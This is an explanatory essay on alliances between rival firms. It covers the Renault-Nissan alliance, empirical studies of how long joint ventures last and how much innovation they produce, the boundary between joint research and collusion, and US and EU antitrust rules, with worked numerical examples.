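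Renault's stake gave it a reason to care about Nissan's profit but didn't remove the conflict between them. Suppose Renault could move a project to one of its own factories, gaining 10 and costing Nissan 20. With its 43.4% stake, Renault would bear 8.7 of that loss and still gain 1.3 overall.

Nissan's one strong threat was to raise its stake in Renault to 25%, at which point Renault would lose its votes in Nissan under Japanese law. In 2015, the French state increased its own holding in Renault to secure double voting rights, which worried Nissan's managers. That December, Renault promised not to interfere in how Nissan was run, and Nissan gained the right to buy more Renault shares if Renault broke the promise. The agreement worked like the threats in the repeated game, because Renault could lose its votes in Nissan if it interfered.

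### Renault and Nissan loosen their ties

In November 2018, Tokyo prosecutors arrested Ghosn, who by then chaired both companies, on charges of understating his pay. He later fled to Lebanon. Ghosn denies wrongdoing and says Nissan executives turned against him because they feared closer integration with Renault.

Renault and Nissan evened out their voting power in November 2023. Renault put 28.4% of Nissan's shares into a trust that doesn't vote them freely on most decisions. Each company kept a 15% stake in the other with full voting rights, so Nissan could vote its Renault shares for the first time. In March 2025, they agreed that either could reduce its stake to 10%. Nissan also dropped a promise to invest in Ampere, Renault's electric-car business. Later that year, Renault recorded a €9.3 billion loss on its Nissan shares.

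Renault still owned about 36% of Nissan in June 2026, including the shares in the trust. That month, Nissan's shareholders voted to remove Motoo Nagai from the board after Renault withheld its support (Koskas, 2026, *Alliance Renault-Nissan*). Nagai had worked for the banking group Mizuho, Nissan's main creditor, and had considerable influence over senior appointments. Renault said it doubted Nagai's independence and was not opposing Nissan's management.

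The vote came as Nissan was looking for another partner. Merger talks with Honda had failed in February 2025, after Honda proposed making Nissan a subsidiary. In June 2026, *« Un projet gagnant-gagnant »* (Baut, 2026) reported that the two firms were close to a technical partnership but that Renault might obstruct it.

Renault has conflicting interests in such a deal. If the partnership added 10 to Nissan's value, Renault would gain 3.6 through its shares in Nissan. But the partnership would also give Nissan a better outside option, which it could use to demand better terms from Renault. Renault should oppose the deal only if it expects to lose more than 3.6 on its joint projects with Nissan.

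In July, Nissan said that its alliance with Renault was solid and that industrial projects would continue, according to Tessier's *Nissan rassure sur son alliance avec Renault* (2026). The next month, Nissan reported an unexpected quarterly profit. Caradisiac's *L’inattendu sursaut financier de Nissan réinterroge l’avenir de ses projets avec Renault* (2026) attributed the profit to cost cuts and strong demand in North America, and considered Nissan's subcontracting agreement with Renault more viable as a result.

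The ownership that kept the alliance together in 1999 later became its main source of conflict. Joint projects have continued even though each firm has less control over the other, which suggests that many of them are worthwhile without that control. But the firms never gave up all their shares in each other, so we can't tell whether the projects would have survived without any shared ownership.

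### Do alliances between rivals last?

Samsung and Sony's venture might have ended in the same way even if the two had not competed in televisions, so researchers have to compare many alliances to find out whether rivalry shortens them. Park and Russo (1996), in *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation*, compared joint ventures in the electronics industry using event history analysis, which estimates how likely a venture that is still running is to end in the next period. The method can also use ventures that are still running when the study ends, so researchers don't have to discard the most durable ones.

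Park and Russo found that a venture was less likely to succeed when its partners competed outside it. The difference was statistically significant, which means that chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but it could still be small. For example, if 10% of ventures end each year, 59% survive for five years. If rivalry raised the yearly figure to 12%, 53% would survive, a difference that a manager could reasonably ignore. If it raised the figure to 20%, only 33% would survive, which would be too large a drop to ignore.

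A study published by the National Academies found a similar pattern in joint ventures for American carmaking research that had received money from the government's Advanced Technology Program. Participants reported less success when the members were direct competitors, were too numerous or had little experience of working together. The study attributes this to weaker trust, less sharing of information and higher coordination costs. The result fits the earlier models of free riding and leaks, though participants' ratings may depend on what they had hoped for.

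Rivalry may also protect an alliance. Ryu points out in *Three Essays on Competition and Cooperation in R and D Alliances* that partners who meet in several markets can retaliate in all of them. In the know-how game, a price war that reduced a cheating firm's payoff by 1 in every later period would lower the discount factor needed for cooperation from 0.40 to 0.33. But a price war also hurts the firm that starts it, so the threat may not be believable.

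Rivalry could therefore increase the temptation to cheat and also make punishment harsher. Park and Russo's result suggests that the temptation had the stronger effect in electronics, but it doesn't show that the same would be true of firms that meet in many markets.

### Similar and different contributions

What each partner contributes also affects how an alliance ends. In *Learning from competing partners*, Dussauge, Garrette and Mitchell (2000) compared two types of alliance between competitors in Europe, North America and Asia. In a "scale" alliance, the partners contribute similar capabilities, as when two carmakers build an engine plant too large for either to use fully alone. In a "link" alliance, they contribute different ones, such as one firm's technology and the other's dealers.

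Link and scale alliances were equally likely to shut down, and at similar ages. But partners were more likely to reorganize link alliances or take them over, while scale alliances more often continued without major changes. Dussauge and colleagues take this as a sign that partners learn more from each other in link alliances. A partner that has learned the other's part of the work may want new terms or no longer need the other firm, as in a learning race.

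S-LCD fits the pattern because it was a link alliance that one partner took over. But Sony sold because panels had become cheap and its television sales had fallen, and neither change required either firm to learn anything. A takeover is therefore an unreliable sign of learning. A more direct test is whether a firm started to patent or manufacture in its partner's field before the alliance changed.

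### Rivalry and innovation

Firms often form alliances with rivals to develop new technology, so how long an alliance lasts may matter less than what it produces. In *Walking the tight rope of coopetition*, Park, Srivastava and Gnyawali (2013) studied how competition and cooperation between partners affected innovation in the semiconductor industry. They found that moderate competition was better for innovation than very strong or very weak competition. Firms also innovated more when competition was moderately high and cooperation was high.

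This is a plausible compromise between the models. Partners that don't compete at all may know little that is useful to each other, and very close competitors have the most to lose from a leak. But the study's "balanced" relationships combine high cooperation with somewhat lower competition, while other authors use the word for equal levels of both. A manager told to balance the two could make opposite decisions depending on which study the advice came from.

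The results also depend on what researchers count as innovation. Park's dissertation, *The Effects of Coopetition and Coopetition Capability on Firm Innovation Performance* (2011), counts joint innovations, innovations that use knowledge from the partnership, and innovations in the partner's own fields. These are reasonable measures of what a partnership produces, but they leave out inventions the firm would otherwise have made alone. Suppose a firm makes ten inventions a year alone, then forms an alliance and makes six alone and three with its partner. Its joint inventions rise from zero to three, but its total falls from ten to nine.

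In a second study, *Impact of coopetition in the alliance portfolio and coopetition experience*, Park, Srivastava and Gnyawali (2014) looked at all of a firm's alliances together. They found that semiconductor firms innovated more if they had worked with rivals before, and that this experience also strengthened the benefit of balanced relationships. Firms may learn to manage alliances with rivals, but those that were bad at it may also have stopped forming them, which would leave the better ones with the most experience.

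Cooperating with rivals may be less useful for developing very new products. In a 2007 study of Spanish manufacturers, María Jesús Nieto and Lluís Santamaría found that firms that collaborated with competitors tended to produce less novel innovations, while those that collaborated with suppliers, customers or research organizations tended to produce more novel ones. This could be because rivals know many of the same things, or because firms keep their most original ideas away from competitors. In either case, rivals could still work well together on a cheaper component or a shared standard.

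Evidence about profits and sales is also mixed. Ritala (2010), in *Coopetitive advantage*, found both benefits and harms from coopetition in earlier studies of firms' performance.

Some of the more positive findings come from questionnaires. Nguyen Van, in *Impact of Entrepreneurial Competencies and Coopetition Strategy on Sustainable Performance*, surveyed 357 business leaders in Ho Chi Minh City and found that a coopetition strategy had a significant effect on performance. But when the same person describes both a firm's strategy and its results, optimism about the company can make both its performance and its relations with competitors sound better than they are.

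### How firms choose their partners

Researchers can usually study only the alliances that firms chose to form, which can hide much of the damage rivalry does. Suppose five possible projects are worth 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and rivalry between the partners lowers the value of any project by 4. Firms go ahead only if they expect a project to be worth at least 2. Partners who aren't rivals would go ahead with all five, which are worth 6 on average. Rivals would go ahead with only the best three, which are worth 4 on average after the loss. A researcher comparing the two groups of alliances would therefore see a difference of 2, half the amount by which rivalry lowers the value of each project.

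| | Projects that go ahead | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Partners that don't compete | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 |
| Rivals, after the loss of 4 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 |

A researcher who compares these alliances will conclude that rivalry lowers payoffs by 2, when it lowers them by 4. The rivals have already rejected the two projects that rivalry would have spoiled, so the comparison leaves those projects out.

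A recent study suggests that managers do select partners in this way. NEOMA Business School's *Rival firms make the best partners when developing new technology*, a press release dated 22 September 2026, describes research by Dina Ribbink, Tingting Yan and Hubert Pun. They interviewed 17 experienced managers, then asked 400 managers to imagine being the purchasing director of an American carmaker and to choose either a competitor or a supplier to help develop a new propulsion system.

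The managers were more likely to choose a competitor if it had a strong position in the target market and its products were unlikely to replace the carmaker's own. It made little difference how innovative the technology was. The headline of the press release overstates the result, because the experiment shows which partners managers choose, not which alliances perform best.

If firms mostly cooperate with rivals whose products aren't close substitutes, alliances between dangerous rivals will probably be rare in the data. We can then learn little from successful alliances between "competitors" about what would happen if the closest competitors worked together.

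Park and Ungson (1997), in *The effect of national culture, organizational complementarity, and economic motivation*, studied 186 joint ventures and found that those between American and Japanese firms lasted longer than those between two American firms. Cultural differences in general had no effect on whether a venture ended. Firms may choose foreign partners more carefully or go abroad only for larger projects, so the result doesn't mean that choosing a Japanese partner would make an American firm's venture last longer.

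### When an ending is a success

Researchers who study survival also have to decide which endings count as failures, because a venture may close when it has finished its work or when one partner buys it. Chief Executive's *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly* describes a joint venture as a kind of option. If the business looks promising, one partner can buy the other out, and the seller leaves with a profit.

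Suppose researchers follow 100 link alliances and 100 scale alliances, and 30 of each shut down. Partners take over another 30 of the link alliances but only 10 of the scale alliances. The failure rates are 60% for link alliances and 40% for scale alliances if every ending counts as a failure, but both are 30% if only shutdowns count. Dussauge and colleagues report the outcomes separately, so their comparison doesn't depend on whether takeovers count as failures.

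S-LCD is hard to classify as a success or a failure, even with full information. It succeeded as a way to make panels, since it supplied both parents for years and they expanded it twice. But Sony sold its shares for less than its half of the capital, and its television business was losing money.

Failures are also harder to find than successes. Firms usually announce a new alliance, but they may let it lapse without announcing it. Researchers who rely on news reports can mistake an inactive alliance for a durable one. Talks that collapse in private leave no record, although they might show most clearly which rivals couldn't agree on how to divide the gains.

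Studies of coopetition may measure rivalry differently. One might count any two firms in the same industry as rivals, another might measure how far their products or patents overlap, and a third might use managers' reports of how competitive the relationship feels. A maker of luxury cars and a maker of small vans are rivals by the first measure but hardly compete by the second, so an alliance between them could be evidence about coopetition in one study and a comparison case in another.

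### Which predictions researchers have tested

The evidence covers some of the models' predictions much better than others:

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Rivalry outside a venture makes it less likely to last | Supported by data on electronics ventures |
| Partners with different skills learn from each other and then change the alliance | Endings fit, but learning is only inferred |
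| Moderate competition with close cooperation helps innovation | Supported by data on semiconductor firms |
| The way partners split profits can change their effort | Supported by laboratory experiments |
| A supplier lowers its wholesale price when it starts selling directly | Contradicted by data from a toy supplier |
| A firm leaves when its outside option becomes better than its share | Illustrated by S-LCD |
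| Dependence leads a firm to invest more in a partnership | Illustrated by a model fitted to S-LCD |

The prediction about outside options would be one of the easier ones to test properly. When panel prices fell, every television maker could buy panels more cheaply, whether or not it owned part of a panel plant. Researchers could look for similar price falls in other industries and compare joint ventures whose owners could switch to the cheaper component with those whose owners needed a special version that nobody else made. If the model is right, ventures in the first group should break up more often after prices fall, even if the partners in both groups got on equally well before.

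## Where cooperation turns into collusion

Rivals can raise their profits by cooperating in ways that help or hurt customers. In the Cournot example from the first section, the firms' profits rose by similar amounts whether they shared know-how or agreed to cut output to 30 units each. But sharing know-how lowered the price from 50 to 46, a gain of 328 for customers, while cutting output raised the price to 70 and cost them 1,400.

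The effect on customers is therefore a better test than the effect on profits. Joint work that lowers costs or creates a product can leave customers better off, while an agreement that only restricts output or raises prices can't. The test is harder to apply when one project combines the two.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the two firms build a joint factory that cuts their unit cost from 10 to 4. If they keep competing, the price falls to 46. But each firm now knows the other's production cost and can see from the factory's order book how much the other is about to sell. If they secretly agreed to restrict output, each would soon notice if the other cheated. With a unit cost of 4, the most profitable price for a cartel is 67, so customers could end up worse off than if the factory had never opened. Having an independent manager take the orders and tell the partners only the total wouldn't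 solve this, because each partner could subtract its own order to find the other's.

A joint standard can raise prices through its royalties. Suppose the firms put their patents in a pool that they own equally, and each pays the pool a royalty of 60 per unit. A firm that sells one more unit pays 60 and gets 30 back, so its effective unit cost rises from 10 to 40. Each firm then makes 30 units and the price is 70, as in the cartel, although they never agreed on a price or a quantity. Even a royalty of 6 would raise the price from 50 to 52. A fixed annual fee would not have this effect, because it doesn't depend on how much a firm sells.

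The effect of sharing sales forecasts depends on whose sales they describe. Suppose the most that any buyer would pay is equally likely to be 100 or 160. If firms A and B don't know which, each makes 40 units. If they can find out by pooling their market data, each makes 30 in the weak market and 50 in the strong one. Each firm's average profit rises from 1,600 to 1,700, and customers' average gain rises from 3,200 to 3,400. But if the firms exchange forecasts of their *own* sales, A can announce that it plans to sell 30 units and wait to see whether B announces the same.

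Software can pass this kind of information between rivals that never meet. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and American authorities have accused the company of using competing landlords' private data to make those recommendations. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the Justice Department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026, and that a court let several states continue their own case.

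### How joint research can support a price agreement

Courts don't enforce price-fixing agreements, so a cartel depends on its members' fear of losing future profits. Joint research can help a cartel by giving rivals a reason to meet and exchange information. Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, describe three other ways it can help. Shared results bring the firms' costs closer together, which makes a price agreement more stable. A research agreement can signal that a firm is willing to cooperate on prices too. And the firms can threaten to end the joint project if anyone breaks the price agreement.

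The threat to end the project lowers the discount factor that a cartel needs. Suppose the joint project is the sharing of know-how that cuts unit costs from 10 to 4. The table applies the threshold for repeated dealings, with *T*, *R* and *P* now a firm's profits from breaking the price agreement, keeping to it, and competing after it fails:

| | *T* | *R* | *P* | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
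| No joint project | 2,025 | 1,800 | 1,600 | 0.53 |
| Project continues if the price agreement fails | 2,233 | 1,985 | 1,764 | 0.53 |
| Project ends if the price agreement fails | 2,233 | 1,985 | 1,600 | 0.39 |

Lower costs alone don't change the threshold, because they raise all three profits in proportion. The threshold falls only when the firms tie the project to the price agreement. Two firms with a discount factor of 0.45 could then fix prices, which they couldn't otherwise.

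Two patient firms that watch each other closely would have a discount factor well above 0.53 anyway. The extra threat matters more when there are many firms (with ten, the threshold without a project is 0.75) or when cheating takes a long time to discover. But like other harsh punishments, it may fail because the firms would rather renegotiate than carry it out.

### Fixing prices while competing in investment

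Economists call it semicollusion when firms fix prices but still compete in research, advertising or capacity. Fershtman and Gandal (1994) showed in *Disadvantageous Semicollusion* that such firms can earn less than they would by competing in everything. Fixing prices makes each customer more profitable, so the firms spend more competing for market share.

Suppose two firms build capacity at a cost of 10 per unit and can then produce at no further cost. The price is again 130 minus total sales. If they compete throughout, each builds 40 units of capacity, sells 40 units at 50 and earns 1,600.

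Now suppose the firms build capacity separately but then fix the price and divide sales in proportion to capacity. Once the capacity exists, they get the most revenue, 4,225, by selling 65 units at a price of 65. Each firm wants a larger share of that revenue, so it keeps building until another unit of capacity would bring in no more than the 10 it costs. Each ends up with about 106 units of capacity, though together they sell only 65 units. After paying for capacity, each earns 1,056.

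Both firms would be better off if they could promise in advance not to fix prices. But once they have built the capacity, fixing the price earns each firm 1,056, compared with about 822 if they competed in quantities. An authority that made price-fixing impossible would raise each firm's profit to 1,600 and lower the price from 65 to 50.

The loss depends on how the cartel divides its sales. If each of the two firms got half the sales regardless of its capacity, neither would have a reason to build more than it needed. In *Capital investments and price agreements in semicollusive markets*, Fershtman and Muller (1986) found conditions under which the cartel's agreement remains stable even though the firms compete in investment.

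Research can lower firms' costs and so offset some of the cartel's markup for customers. Brod and Shivakumar (1999), in *Advantageous Semi-Collusion*, added research spillovers and found that this kind of cartel could leave firms and customers both better off or both worse off. Steen and Sørgard's survey *Semicollusion* (2009) also covers the opposite arrangement, much closer to coopetition, in which firms compete on price but cooperate on something else.

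### Research agreements and prices in the laboratory

In *Does R&D cooperation facilitate price collusion?*, Suetens (2008) tested whether research agreements affect pricing. At Tilburg University, 114 students were split into 57 pairs and played managers of competing firms. They chose a price in each of 35 rounds and set their research spending every five rounds. Some pairs could sign a binding contract on research, but none could make a contract on prices or talk to each other.

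Suetens measured collusion on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price that maximizes the pair's joint profit, given the research they had done. The averages were:

| | No spillovers | Full spillovers |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts not available | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Contracts available but none signed | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| Contract signed | 0.49 | 0.41 |

Twenty pairs signed contracts in some periods and not in others, and they colluded more when they had a contract. This suggests that the difference wasn't simply due to more cooperative people signing contracts. The same pattern appeared in an extra test in which participants changed partners every five rounds, though there was less collusion overall. Pairs may still have signed when relations were already good, in which case the contract would be partly a result of cooperation instead of its cause.

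With full spillovers, average research per firm was 10.6 without the option of a contract and 17.4 with it, which lowered the average unit cost from about 29 to 15. Under Suetens's formula for competitive prices, a saving of that size would have cut the price by about 10. Instead, the average price was 93.5 in both cases, so customers got none of the saving. Without spillovers, research hardly changed and the average price rose from 94.3 to 103.2.

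Suetens suggests that the effects would be at least this large in real joint projects, because managers can meet and talk. But the experiment may also have made collusion easier than it is in practice, because each market had only two sellers and the students faced no risk of prosecution.

### Research ventures and market shares

Investigators rarely have the cost data they would need to measure collusion in real markets. Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014), in *Collusion Through Joint R&D*, looked at market shares instead. Suppose three firms compete in quantities, each with a unit cost of 10, and two of them form a research venture:

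| | Partners' combined share | Price |
|---|---|---|
| No venture | 67% | 40 |
| Venture cuts the partners' unit costs to 4 | 71% | 37 |
| Partners restrict output together | 50% | 50 |
| Both | 54% | 48 |

Partners with lower costs sell more and gain market share, while partners that collude sell less and lose some of their customers to the third firm. If both happen, the change in market share shows which effect is stronger.

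The data covered 785 research ventures registered in the United States between 1985 and 1999. Duso and colleagues allowed for each firm's earlier market share and research spending, and used its past patents to help separate the effect of joining a venture from the reasons for joining. In the 2010 version of the study, joining a venture had almost no effect on market share on average, but this average concealed large differences:

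| Type of venture | Change in a firm's market share over three years (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No members from the same industry | +3.4 |
| Small network of competitors | +0.4 (not significant) |
| Medium network of competitors | −0.9 (weakly significant) |
| Large network of competitors | −2.8 |

Here the size of a firm's network is the proportion of its competitors that it meets across all its ventures. Firms in large networks had an average market share of 16%, so a loss of 2.8 percentage points was substantial. Duso and colleagues estimate that a network becomes a problem once it includes about 18% of a firm's competitors.

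Large ventures might also lose market share because they are hard to manage. To check this, Duso and colleagues looked at large networks of firms that didn't compete with each other and found that their members gained market share. This doesn't entirely rule out the management explanation, because withheld know-how and leaks are worse problems between rivals.

Another explanation involves no price-fixing. In the models of shared research, rivals that set their research budgets jointly do less research when spillovers are low. Their costs would then fall more slowly than those of outsiders, and they would lose market share while still competing fully for customers. The results are therefore stronger evidence that large networks of rivals hurt customers than that their members fixed prices.

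Duso and colleagues also cite a study by Eric Helland and Michelle Goeree of the US leniency programme, which rewards cartel members for confessing. After the United States strengthened the programme in 1993, fewer firms joined registered research ventures, as we would expect if some had been using them to collude. Congress also opened registration to more kinds of venture that year, which should have led more firms to join.

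### How the law draws the line

American courts treat price-fixing as illegal in itself, whatever the firms' reasons. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the effects on competition. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires courts to use this rule for joint research ventures. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to standards development organizations in 2004.

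The law, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, also limits damages. A customer that wins an antitrust case can normally collect three times its loss. If the partners notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement, they owe only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, for conduct the notice covers.

The Act doesn't protect exchanges of information about costs, sales or prices unless the venture reasonably requires them. It also doesn't protect agreements that divide up markets or restrict how each partner sells its other products. Joint production in existing plants qualifies only if it involves a new product or technology. The limit on damages protects an organization that develops standards but not the firms that take part in developing them.

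Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but allows exceptions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) set out four conditions for an exception. The agreement must produce efficiency gains, the restriction must be indispensable to those gains, consumers must get a share of them, and some competition must remain. In the know-how example, customers get a share because a fall of 6 in unit cost lowers the price by 4.

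Some agreements are so likely to do harm that the Commission doesn't need to examine their effects. These are called restrictions "by object", and the Commission interprets the category strictly, according to Latham & Watkins' *Revised Horizontal Regime*. By contrast, regulations exempt certain research and production agreements in advance. When an agreement covers both research and production, the Commission generally treats it as a research agreement if joint production depends on the research succeeding.

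The United States currently has no equivalent guidelines. In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They said the document no longer gave reliable guidance and told firms to consult the statutes and court decisions instead. According to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, the old guidelines included "safety zones" for some collaborations.

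In February 2026, the two agencies asked for comments on a replacement, due by 24 April. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the withdrawal, said it had left millions of businesses "in the dark". The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and had not published new guidelines by late November. The withdrawal didn't change the 1984 Act or its extensions, so registered ventures keep their protection.

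### The cost of strict and lenient rules

Uncertainty about the law can stop projects that would have helped customers. Suppose the two firms in the know-how example think there is a 10% chance that a court will mistake their project for the price agreement. That agreement would have overcharged customers by 20 on each of 60 units, or 1,200, so triple damages would be 3,600. The expected penalty of 360 is more than the 328 the project adds to their combined profit, so they abandon it. If they owed only single damages, the expected penalty would be 120 and they would go ahead.

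In 1993, Congress found that firms may have mistakenly believed that antitrust law discouraged useful joint innovation, according to the U.S. Code. Some models suggest that the loss from avoiding such cooperation could be large. In *The gains from cooperative R&D with a concave technology and spillovers*, Lambertini and Rossini (2004) found that a single shared laboratory was best for both the firms and society at every level of spillovers, but they assumed that the partners would still compete for customers.

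Weak penalties also do harm, because they deter fewer price agreements. The price agreement adds 400 to the firms' combined profit, so triple damages deter it if the chance of being caught is above one in nine. With single damages, the chance would have to be above one in three. This is a good reason for the Act to exclude price agreements from its limit on damages, even when the firms also run a registered venture.

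How much risk of collusion customers should accept depends on how much they would gain from the joint research. In the earlier example, with spillovers of 0.8, joint research lowered the price from 10.23 to 8.58, while joint research and joint sales raised it to 10.60. A rule that allowed joint research would benefit customers on average unless the chance that it led to joint sales was above about 83%. With spillovers of 0.2, joint research raised the price even when the firms competed fully for customers, so the same rule would hurt customers even without collusion.

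A general exemption would apply to both cases. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports antitrust experts' views on safety agreements between AI developers. Most of the experts opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance, and one warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

Authorities could also examine all of a firm's ventures together. In 1997, the chip maker Texas Instruments met 22 of its 127 competitors through registered research ventures, but no more than 11 of them in any one venture. A review of any single venture would therefore have missed at least half of those 22 competitors.
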